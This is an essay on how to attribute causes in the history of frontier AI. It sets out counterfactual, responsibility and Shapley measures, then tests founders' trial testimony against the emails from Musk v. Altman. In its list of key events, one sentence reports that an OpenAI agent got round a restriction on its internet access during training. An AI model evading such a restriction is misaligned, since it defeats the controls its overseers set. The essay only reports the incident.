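# Attributing causes to people, firms and ideas in the history of frontier AI

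## What a claim about causes in AI history can mean

Causal attribution in the history of artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to work out which people, firms, decisions and ideas made the technology what it is, and how much each mattered. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date and the firms that build them. Causal claims come from historians, economists, founders, founders' critics, and the lawyers on both sides of lawsuits between founders. They sometimes disagree about what happened, but quite often they agree on that and are using the same words to defend different claims.

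The sentence "OpenAI started the AI race" can mean several things. One speaker may mean only that OpenAI was the first to publish, build or sell some kind of system. That is a claim of priority, and a dated document can settle it once everyone agrees on what OpenAI was supposedly first at. Another may mean that OpenAI contributed more than its rivals did, which is a claim about amounts. Someone else may mean that there would have been no race without OpenAI, or that a race would have come anyway, but some years later or between other firms with different habits about secrecy and safety. Many speakers also mean that OpenAI is to blame for the race.

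Being first, changing the course of events and deserving blame do not always go together. A firm that is first may make almost no difference if a rival was only a month behind. The extreme case is multiple discovery, in which two or more people or groups independently make the same finding. Firms can also matter a great deal without being first at anything, by supplying money or machines. A founder who changes the course of events may deserve little blame if nobody in that position could have foreseen the result.

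### With it and without it

All of these claims, except those about priority, depend on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had one thing in the past been different. The simplest way to use one is the but-for test from injury law, in which X is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without X. The test works well when one careless driver hits one pedestrian. It fails under overdetermination, when several causes were each enough to produce the outcome, so removing any one changes nothing. If two labs each finish the same system in the same week, neither is a but-for cause of the system's existence, even though both built it.

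For technology, a date is often more informative than a yes or no. The counterfactual delay of X is how much later an outcome would have come without it:

counterfactual delay = date without X − date with X

If a system appeared in 2020 and would have appeared in 2023 without a certain firm, that firm's counterfactual delay is three years. A delay of zero means the firm made no difference to the date, and a negative delay means the firm held the system back. If the system would never have appeared without the firm, the delay is infinite, and the firm is a but-for cause. The delay doesn't capture the form the system would have taken. The 2023 system might have come from another country, or from a lab that gave it away.

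The German sociologist Max Weber worked through the same problem for wars and revolutions in his 1906 essay "Objective possibility and adequate causation in historical explanation". Heidelberger (2010), in *From Mill via Von Kries to Max Weber*, reports that Weber was embarrassed by how much he was "plundering" from Johannes von Kries, a physiologist and theorist of probability. Weber was answering the historian Eduard Meyer, who thought it pointless to ask whether the wars of Hannibal, Frederick the Great and Bismarck would have broken out had those men decided otherwise. Weber replied that anyone who calls such a decision important is already assuming something about what would have happened without it.

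In Weber's test, the historian imagines one component of the situation gone or altered and leaves the rest alone. The historian then works out what to expect next from the facts of that situation and general experience of how people behave in situations like it. The component was causally unimportant if the same result would still be likely in the respects that interest the historian, and it mattered if a different result was "objectively possible". Weber meant this phrase as a claim about forces that were really present, which others can check. An example is the claim that a priestly, Persian-sponsored culture was possible in Greece had Persia won at Marathon. This differs from the everyday use in "it's possible that the train has left", which admits the speaker's ignorance.

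Meyer himself had dismissed two shots that set off street fighting in Berlin in March 1848 as a cause, because any accident would have done the same. Weber noticed that this was a counterfactual too, and that it overlooked timing. The shots may have determined when the fighting broke out, and a later outbreak might have gone differently. This is a case of counterfactual delay in which the delay can also change what eventually arrives.

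Weber distinguished "adequate" causes, which favour a type of result under most combinations of other circumstances, from "chance" causes, which produced the result only in the particular case. When a loaded die lands on six, the loading is an adequate cause and the particular flick of the wrist is a chance cause. Weber thought historians could judge that one factor favoured an outcome more than another did, but could not put a number on it, because history offers no long run of identical cases. Anyone who attributes a percentage of AI progress to a firm or an idea is attempting something Weber thought could not be done, and needs to explain what repeated cases the figure is based on.

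The American philosopher David Lewis gave the counterfactual idea its best-known modern form in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, revised 2024) describes his theory and its problems. For Lewis, one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. The test is whether the effect still occurs in the possible courses of events that lack the supposed cause but otherwise differ least from what actually happened. Where chance plays a part, it is enough that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. Most defensible claims about AI firms are of this weaker kind.

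Two of Lewis's conditions matter in AI history. The first is that the past stays fixed until just before the change. If we ask what would have happened without OpenAI, we must keep 2015 as it was, with the same researchers looking for jobs, the same fear of Google and the same rich men willing to pay. This rules out reasoning that if nobody founded OpenAI, nobody can have been worried, and that without the worry there would have been no rival lab either. The second condition is that cause and effect must be distinct events. If "the AI race" means the rivalry between OpenAI and Google, then OpenAI is part of the race and, by this condition, can't be its cause.

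Lewis had much more trouble with backup causes. Two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second lowers his gun when he sees the first fire. The first assassin plainly caused the death, yet the dictator would have died without her. Philosophers call this pre-emption, as opposed to a true tie. Lewis's repair was to trace the dependence in steps: the death depended on the bullet in flight, because the second assassin had given up by then, and the bullet depended on the first assassin's aim. The repair fails when the backup never gives up. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, the shattering does not depend on her rock even when it is in mid-air, because Billy's is right behind and would break the bottle anyway.

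By 2000 Lewis had a new proposal, that a cause influences whether, when and how its effect happens. If Suzy had thrown her rock a little sooner, the bottle would have broken a little sooner, whereas the same change to Billy's throw would have made no difference. This idea can help historians, because a lab that reached a result first ought to have left its own marks on the timing and design of what followed. Historians can look for such marks through process tracing, which tests a causal claim by checking the record for the traces that each rival explanation should have left.

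But something can influence an event without being a cause of it. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire that would otherwise have started in January, and the forest burns in February. The rain influenced the fire in many ways, but we would ordinarily call it a cause of the delay, not of the fire. (By the formula above, the rain's counterfactual delay is minus one month.) Similarly, the claim that an AI firm brought a technology forward by two years can often be true and checkable even when the claim that the firm caused the technology is confused.

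Lewis held that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third. Historians rely on this principle when they trace a war back to a distant quarrel. The standard counterexample is a hiker who sees a boulder coming, ducks, and walks on. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to keep walking, yet few people would say that the boulder caused him to keep walking, though Lewis was willing to. Anyone who traces a causal chain from an early warning about AI, through the lab it inspired, to a product that the lab released ten years later has to decide whether to agree with him.

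### A milestone with three contributors

Measures of contribution can differ widely even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose a milestone required advanced chips, C, and at least one of two competent labs, A and B. All three were present, and the milestone was reached.

Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause if the milestone would not have happened without it. The chips pass, but neither lab does, because lab B would have done the work without lab A, and lab A without lab B. Richard Wright's NESS test, also from law, is more forgiving. It counts a factor as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with Halpern's own approach. The chips and lab A are sufficient together but not alone, so both pass, and the same is true of the chips and lab B. The NESS test therefore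 counts all three as causes, but it does not rank them.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives a way to rank causes. It defines a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before changing that factor alone would change the outcome. In its example of an election with eleven voters, if the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people must switch before any one supporter becomes decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, every supporter is already decisive and has a degree of 1. In the milestone case, the outcome already depends on the chips, so k is 0 and C scores 1. Lab A becomes decisive only if B is absent, which is one change, so k is 1 and A scores 1/2. B scores 1/2 for the same reason. The scores add up to 2 rather than 1 because they are not shares of a total.

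The Shapley value divides a whole into shares. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. If contributors join one at a time, each contributor's share is the average of what they add on joining, taken over all possible orders. Three contributors can join in six orders, and in each order the one who makes the milestone possible by joining gets full credit.

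| Order of joining | Possible once this contributor joins |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

The chips complete the set in four orders out of six, so C's share is 2/3. Each lab completes it in one order and gets 1/6. The shares add up to 1.

So lab A has a score of zero, a half or a sixth, and each correctly answers a different question. A government that wants to know what it could have withheld to stop the milestone needs the but-for answer, which is zero because closing lab A would not have stopped it. Someone who wants to know how close A came to being decisive should use the degree of responsibility, which is a half because A was one absence away. A committee dividing a single prize needs shares that add up to the whole, so it needs something like the Shapley value, which gives A a sixth. Individual counterfactual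 contributions can add up to more than the whole. *Shapley values*, an introductory example on an Effective Altruism Forum site, has three players whose separate contributions total 500, more than the value of what they jointly hold, so there is not enough money to pay everyone what the group would lose without them.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide blame and impose three conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Renaming the parties must not change anyone's share. If a party adds more to every possible group in one scenario than in another, its share must not be smaller in the first. The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also bases a measure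 of responsibility on the Shapley value, with the further property that an agent who contributes nothing gets no share.

The proof depends on its conditions, and the requirement that shares add up is the easiest to doubt. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher Cooper, who in 1968 compared some joint actions to a good stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no single ingredient is responsible for a set percentage of it. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019), a paper about databases, discusses one rival measure that equals the Banzhaf index, in which every possible group of the other parties counts equally. For the milestone, it gives C 3/4 and each lab 1/4. According to the paper, the justification for preferring one measure to another "is yet to be established", although it uses Shapley's.

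The scores also respond differently to the number of rivals, as a little arithmetic on the same example shows.

| Labs able to do the work | But-for causes | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Chips and the lab | Chips 1, lab 1 | Chips 1/2, lab 1/2 |
| Two | Chips | Chips 1, each lab 1/2 | Chips 2/3, each lab 1/6 |
| Three | Chips | Chips 1, each lab 1/3 | Chips 3/4, each lab 1/12 |

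A lab's Shapley share shrinks faster than its degree of responsibility as the number of other labs that could have done the job grows. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that the degree of responsibility depends on the fewest changes needed and ignores how many such sets of changes exist, whereas the Shapley value averages over every possible group. Both scores depend heavily on what other firms could have done, even if those firms never tried.

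The shares depend on how a historian divides the contributors into parties. If we describe the chips as the work of two indispensable companies, a designer and a manufacturer, the example has four parties and twenty-four orders. Each chip company gets 5/12, so the combined share of the chips rises from 2/3 to 5/6, even though nothing in the world has changed. A historian who lists a lab's founders, funders and engineers separately but enters "hardware" as one item has therefore influenced the result before looking at any evidence.

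The labs' scores of 1/2 also assume a tie. Suppose instead that A finished first and B would have finished a month later. B is now like Billy, and its degree of responsibility in Chockler and Halpern's account is 0. A's is either 1/2 or 1, depending on whether one allows a world in which B goes ahead and fails for no apparent reason. The Shapley calculation doesn't depend on who finished first, as long as either lab would have been enough, so B's share is still 1/6.

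Chips rank first on every one of these measures, yet histories of AI are mostly about people. This is partly because people single out some causes and ignore others. If a gardener fails to water the flowers and they die, people blame the gardener. The flowers would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, but nobody expected her to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a good deal of evidence that context affects such judgements, and it leaves open whether the Queen's neglect is no cause at all or merely one not worth mentioning. In the history of AI, an unusual decision stands out, while a supply of chips that everyone took for granted is easy to overlook, even though it may have mattered more.

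### Blame and thanks

Blame also depends on what the person believed. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen, where only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because Chockler and Halpern define blame as a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations he thinks possible.

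The definition also applies to the milestone. Suppose the founder of lab A is sure of the chips and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that lab B will do the same work in the same month. A's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if B does the work and 1 if it doesn't, so the founder's degree of blame is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6. If he had been certain that B would do the work, his degree of blame would have been 0.5. Under this definition, the defence that "somebody else would have done it" therefore reduces the founder's blame, but with a single rival it can't reduce it below 0.5.

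Blame depends on whose beliefs are used to judge it. A doctor who did not know of a drug's side effects is blameless given what he believed, but may be quite blameworthy given what he ought to have known. A third standard is what he believed after the patient died. Chockler and Halpern point out that legal theorists have used all three, and disputes about what AI founders should have foreseen tend to switch between them. Chockler and Halpern's definitions also leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, so a high score is not yet a moral verdict.

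Friedenberg and Halpern consider the harder case, in which everyone has the excuse. A hundred fishermen share a lake, and if ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each sees that his own restraint would save nothing. Each fisherman's individual degree of blame is therefore close to zero, even though together they kill all the fish. An AI company that says its rivals would carry on without it is using the fishermen's argument, which may well be sound for each company taken alone.

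Their answer is to judge the group first. Its blame depends on how much the members could have lowered the chance of disaster by coordinating, and on what coordination would have cost them. Fishermen with no common language are hardly to blame for overfishing, but they are very much to blame if they could easily have agreed on a fine for it. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members, and a member's share also depends on what acting differently would have cost her. In one example, a committee of seven votes down a good bill. Two members hold the same beliefs, but changing her vote would have cost the first 2,000 units and the second only 500. Given those beliefs, the whole group's blame is about 0.39, the first member's is about 0.07 and the second's is about 0.12.

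Whether AI firms were to blame for a race depends less on whether any one of them could have stopped it alone than on whether they could have stopped it together without too great a sacrifice. That depends on law, trust and money. Praise for good outcomes presumably works the same way, except that the need for a great sacrifice, which excuses people who didn't act, earns more praise for those who did.

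### What goes into a model

The chips in the example stand for compute, one of the three ingredients that AI researchers usually distinguish; the other two are data and algorithms. A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has many billions of them. They start out random, so the model produces nonsense until training adjusts them. To train a language model, a program feeds it a passage of text, and the model gives a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. The program compares these probabilities with the actual next word, works out which way a small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction, and makes those changes. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can continue text it was not trained on. Developers then turn it into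 an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, on human ratings, or on tasks whose results a computer can check.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Doubling either the number of parameters or the amount of text roughly doubles the compute. Graphics chips, originally designed for video games, suit the work because they do thousands of these operations at once. Data are the texts, images and ratings that the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods for structuring the model, adjusting its parameters and preparing the data. When a better method lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute, researchers call this algorithmic progress.

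A model needs some of each of the three ingredients, so all three pass the but-for test. The interesting disputes are about how much each contributed, which the test does not measure. A clever method can partly make up for missing chips, and a firm with plenty of chips can get by with clumsy methods. Crediting one ingredient with an advance therefore means estimating what the others would have achieved without it.

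A few events come up repeatedly in these disputes. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with AlexNet, a model they had trained on two graphics chips. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Sutskever and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models since. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Musk's lawsuit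 against OpenAI came to trial in California in 2026. That August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic announced that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after one of its agents got round a restriction on internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause further training with tools for its most capable models.

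## Emails, court exhibits and other documents of the time

Historians usually trust a document written at the time over a later recollection of the same events, mainly because its author did not yet know how things would turn out. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk by email that big clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less than ideas from top people. In July 2017 he wrote that hardware set the limits of what AI researchers could achieve. A reader who had only his later statements might never learn that he changed his mind. Documents of the time also preserve failed predictions, which people tend to leave out of their memoirs. In the same July email, Sutskever predicted that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) by the end of August.

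A document of the time can still mislead, because its author wanted something from its readers. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that its backers had committed $1 billion. Nineteen days earlier, Musk had told his co-founder Greg Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should say $1 billion. He promised to cover whatever nobody else provided. OpenAI later said that Musk had given the non-profit under $45 million and that everyone else together had given over $90 million, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). A historian who had only the announcement would overestimate the lab's funding several times over.

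### Musk v. Altman

Much of this correspondence is public only because the founders fell out. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Sam Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" when OpenAI acquired a for-profit arm. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the exhibits ran to hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes. They included Brockman's diaries, and texts in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta discussed possibly buying OpenAI together.

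Much of this material is now public. The Tech Emails Files, an online archive, lists individual trial exhibits. The online collection *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* arranges emails from the court filings by date and adds those that OpenAI had released itself. OpenAI (2024) published one such selection, with its own commentary, as *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

On 18 May, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim and could not recover for any harm before August 2021, as CBS News explained in *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The nine jurors were only advising the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted their finding. On the verdict form, which The Decoder reproduces in *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*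 (2026), the jurors answered the questions about lateness but did not get to the question of whether OpenAI had broken a promise. They also did not decide who founded OpenAI or why. Their only historical finding was that Musk knew by 2021 about the conduct he complained of.

Musk announced at once that he would appeal, but months later he was still waiting for permission, although The Decoder's headline said he was already appealing. American federal courts normally hear an appeal only after the trial judge has resolved every claim in the case, and Gonzalez Rogers had left the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for a second phase. On 19 May Musk asked her for an early final judgment on the first phase, which Rule 54(b) of the federal rules allows when there is no just reason for delay. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary written after 10 August, reported that she had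 not yet entered one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The appeal that Blumberg described in July in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* belongs to a separate lawsuit, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Process tracing, introduced above as a search for the traces that rival explanations should have left, has a standard set of tests. The American political scientist Stephen Van Evera named them in 1997, and later writers put them in terms of probability. For any piece of evidence, the historian asks how likely it would be if the claim were true, and how likely if the rival claim were true:

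likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the rival is true

A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 favours the rival, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence does not help choose between them. Failing to find the evidence also has a ratio, calculated from the probability of not finding it under each explanation. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the pattern.

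| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if the rival is true | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 98% | 50% | 2 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 98% | 1% | 98 | 0.02 |

Straw-in-the-wind evidence barely changes the odds that a causal claim is true. In June 2015, for example, Altman told Musk that his public support would probably be really helpful for recruiting. Altman was a little more likely to write this if Musk was crucial to recruitment, but he would have had reason to write it even if Musk was not.

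A claim that fails a hoop test can be rejected, but passing the test does little to confirm it. Musk's claim that he coined the name "OpenAI" passes one, because the name doesn't appear in anything written before his colleagues consulted him about names. On 20 November 2015 Altman was still calling the project "YC AI", after Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he ran. Two days later Brockman told Musk that he, Altman and Sutskever were thinking about new names and would love his input. If Brockman had used "OpenAI" in an earlier email, that would have cast serious doubt on Musk's claim.

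Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports a claim if found, but its absence barely weakens the claim. For example, a company registration supports the claim that Musk was willing in 2017 to turn OpenAI into a for-profit. On 15 September that year, his wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI reproduces the registration. Musk is very unlikely to have ordered it if he opposed any for-profit. But he could have favoured one without getting round to the paperwork, so the claim would still have been plausible without the registration.

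Doubly decisive evidence is rare. A complete, dated ledger of donations to OpenAI would come close to settling whether Musk supplied all the early money, because the early entries would name only him if he did and other donors if he didn't.

A historian can combine the evidence with an earlier belief by multiplying the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio. For example, Musk may have proposed OpenAI to Altman, or Altman to Musk. On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk to ask whether it would be good for Y Combinator to start a "Manhattan Project for AI", without mentioning any earlier conversation about it. As an illustration, the chance of such an email might be 10 per cent if Musk had already proposed the lab to Altman, and 50 per cent if Altman was the one proposing it. The likelihood ratio for Musk's version would then be 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. A historian who began with even odds should end with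 odds of 1 to 5 for Musk's version, a probability of about 17 per cent, and one who began at 3 to 1 in its favour should end at 3 to 5, or about 38 per cent.

We can repeat the multiplication for each email in the file only if each one adds new information. Altman sent Musk a fuller plan a month later, but once we know about the May email, we would expect a plan to follow no matter who had the idea first. Multiplying by 0.2 again would count much of the same evidence twice.

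By the same arithmetic, a founder's sworn claim to have had the idea is weak evidence on its own. A founder who has wrongly come to believe it over ten years is about as likely to swear to it as one who did have the idea, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Musk's claims and the emails

Musk told the jury that he had come up with the idea and the name for OpenAI, recruited the key people and provided the initial funding. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports both this account and that of OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, who said that the other founders put in "sweat equity" while Musk came by every few weeks to give advice and occasionally shout at people for being slow.

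Musk says the idea came from a quarrel with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided it was an open-source non-profit. The email of 25 May casts some doubt on this account. In it, Altman wrote that nobody could stop the development of AI, that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first, and that some sort of non-profit could hold the technology on the world's behalf. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". In June Altman sent a plan for a group of seven to ten people and a five-member governing board, and Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

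The claim that Musk brought the project to Altman looks doubtful, though they could have discussed it in person first. Musk could still have thought of such a lab independently without mentioning it in an email. Both men may well have had the same idea, which was not a very surprising one for people worried about Google.

The emails are also consistent with the claim about the name, but they do not prove it. The first email in the collection to use "OpenAI" is Musk's draft of the launch announcement, dated 8 December 2015. Nobody proposes the name in the published emails, so somebody probably suggested it aloud between 22 November and 8 December.

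Musk also testified that "open" stood for "open source". OpenAI's founding charter, written in December 2015, referred to "open source technology for the public benefit", according to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*. In January 2016, after an outsider warned the founders that giving away powerful AI could be dangerous, Sutskever wrote to the others that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. He added that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and that openness was useful for recruiting in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. His testimony is consistent with the charter, but he left out this email and the founders' private agreement that open source would not last.

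Credit for recruitment is harder to assign. Musk says that he won Sutskever over from Google, and that Page never spoke to him again. In the emails, Altman and Brockman do most of the hiring. In November 2015 Brockman was sending out offer letters at a salary of $175,000. On 11 December, with the announcement due that afternoon and Google's DeepMind rumoured to be planning counter-offers, Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes. Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. Musk also offered to call anyone who seemed uncertain, and in February 2016 he told Brockman to raise the pay. The emails rule out the claim that Musk did the recruiting alone. If he did persuade Sutskever, he probably did it by telephone or over dinner, so the emails would not show it.

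Musk claimed, as reported in The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, that OpenAI got its computing power through his connections and that only he could get Satya Nadella of Microsoft on the telephone. Yet in September 2016 it was Altman who brought him Microsoft's terms, which were $60 million worth of computing for $10 million if OpenAI also promoted Microsoft's products. Musk replied that the condition made him feel nauseous, and Altman said Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. Four days later an aide to Musk reported that Microsoft would do a $50 million deal with no promotion attached. A call from Musk to Nadella might explain the better terms, but so might Altman's haggling.

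Reporters in court quoted Musk's sworn testimony about funding differently. Gold and colleagues quote him as "providing the initial funding". The Indian Express has "provided all of the initial funding", and Mint also includes the word "all", which makes the claim much easier to refute. Musk gave $38 million. If others gave more than $90 million, his share of the non-profit's donations was under 30 per cent. The published totals are not broken down by date, so he could still have provided all the funding for the first few months.

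Musk has said that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit and chose not to. Altman had suggested a non-profit in May 2015, but on 20 November Musk told him that the planned structure did not seem optimal and that a standard company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. Musk's draft of 8 December describes a non-profit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". He seems to have changed his mind within three weeks, and the emails in between contain no explanation.

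Altman's testimony also needs to be checked against documents of the time. He told the court that the co-founders felt no single person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Sutskever and Brockman did object to Musk on 20 September 2017 that his terms for the for-profit could leave him with absolute control. But they also admitted that they had not pressed the point earlier because they were thinking about their own financial return, and that only Altman had stood his ground. They then asked Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and whether AGI was truly his main motive. These admissions are good evidence because they embarrassed the people who wrote them. They show that Altman's account of what the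 co-founders felt is accurate for that day but oversimplifies the weeks before it.

Musk's terms were less absolute than OpenAI's summary of them. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". OpenAI's commentary quotes only the first half of that sentence, and the second half appears in the email printed underneath. Musk would appoint four directors and the other founders three, but the board would grow to sixteen, leaving his appointees with a quarter of the seats. He similarly told jurors that he expected new investors to dilute his majority quickly, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The company was never formed, so we can't know whether he would have given up control.

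Testimony that matches an old email is not always independent evidence. When Musk broke off the talks in September 2017, he wrote that without a firm commitment from the others he was "just being a fool" giving them free funding for a start-up. At the trial in 2026, he said that he had been a fool and had given them free funding to create a start-up. He may have remembered the feeling that exactly, or he may have reread the email, as witnesses generally do before they testify.

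None of this shows whether OpenAI would have existed without Musk. The emails are better evidence about the later years than about 2015, because Musk actually left. He stopped funding OpenAI in September 2017 and resigned in February 2018. In December 2018 Altman told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years even with aggressive growth, so by then it did not need his money to survive. Musk replied that without dramatic changes OpenAI had a 0 per cent chance, "not 1%", of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google.

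The only evidence about causes in 2015 is opinion. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in 2017 that the OpenAI non-profit had succeeded because both Musk and Altman were in it. They may well have been right, but they were trying to keep Musk at the time.

### What the record leaves out

Before an American trial, each side's lawyers can demand documents that bear on its claims, and that is how these exhibits were gathered. The claims were about promises, money and control, so the exhibits contain a lot about board seats and very little about research decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reports that Gonzalez Rogers also made it clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI. The trial is therefore a poor source for what the founders believed about those dangers.

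Each side chooses which documents to show. OpenAI's selection includes Musk's November 2015 complaint about the structure but omits the draft he wrote eighteen days later in praise of a non-profit. Fortune reported Musk's line that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it" as a sign that he had endorsed its fundraising. The line reads quite differently in its original context, the email in which he put OpenAI's chances at 0 per cent.

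Redactions matter as well, though some are trivial. OpenAI blacked out a name in Musk's remark about who held humanity's future in his hands, but The Tech Emails Files has the same email with "Demis", meaning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. A more frustrating redaction interrupts what is probably the most interesting passage in the selection for the history of language models. In December 2018, less than two years before GPT-3, Altman told Musk that OpenAI was making fast progress on language. OpenAI blacked out what comes next, and the text resumes with Altman's hope that "this unsupervised learning" (training on raw data that nobody has labelled) would lead to models that could do hard things.

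Even the times on the emails need care. Musk received the warning about open AI at 10:12 a.m. Central on 2 January 2016 and forwarded it at 8:18 a.m., presumably Pacific, which would be six minutes later. OpenAI's page also gives three successive emails from September 2017 the same time, 2:17 p.m., which looks like a copying error. According to a comment under *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, another email was left out by accident because its thread had an odd structure. Anyone whose argument depends on who wrote first should check the filed exhibit.

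Some subjects never got into writing. In the same December 2018 email, Altman offered to talk about fundraising and hardware but said he preferred not to put either in email. Other messages went through Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's companies who had a personal relationship with him and passed news between the two sides. Her August 2017 notes on what Brockman and Sutskever wanted are detailed and useful, but they are her summary, written for Musk.

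This limits what anyone can infer from the absence of a document. One commenter under the email collection concluded that powerful people never meet to reason through the consequences of what they are doing, citing the lack of such talk in minutes and emails of this kind. Another called this overstated and pointed out that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the risks of advanced AI. If a serious private conversation has a one in ten chance of leaving a document that later becomes public, finding no document has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which is very weak evidence that the conversation didn't happen.

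Chat messages are often deleted before anyone can ask for them. In March 2023 James Donato, a federal judge in California, found that Google had failed to keep employees' chats it had to preserve for a lawsuit over its app store. Many of these chats were deleted after 24 hours unless someone turned history on, and Google had left that choice to each employee. OpenAI's founders feared Google more than any other firm, so a gap in its records makes it harder to check whether their fears were reasonable.

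Former staff can fill such gaps only if they are free to talk. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit papers barred departing employees from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the threat within days and released former employees from most of these agreements, but ex-employees interviewed before then had a great deal of money at stake.

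The rest of Musk v. Altman may be resolved in private. In July 2026 Gonzalez Rogers appointed a retired judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate, as NDTV Profit reported in *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. According to Mondaq, he has to tell the court only whether the mediation took place and whether it settled the case. A settlement would probably mean no second trial and no second batch of exhibits. The terms may also stay private. In September Apple settled in Musk's separate lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI, and the judge refused to let OpenAI see the terms, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026). Since the judge withheld them even from a defendant in the case, historians are unlikely to see them either.

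No comparable trial has made public the founding correspondence of DeepMind or Anthropic. Histories of frontier AI that rely on private emails will therefore be mostly about OpenAI, whether or not it was the most important company.

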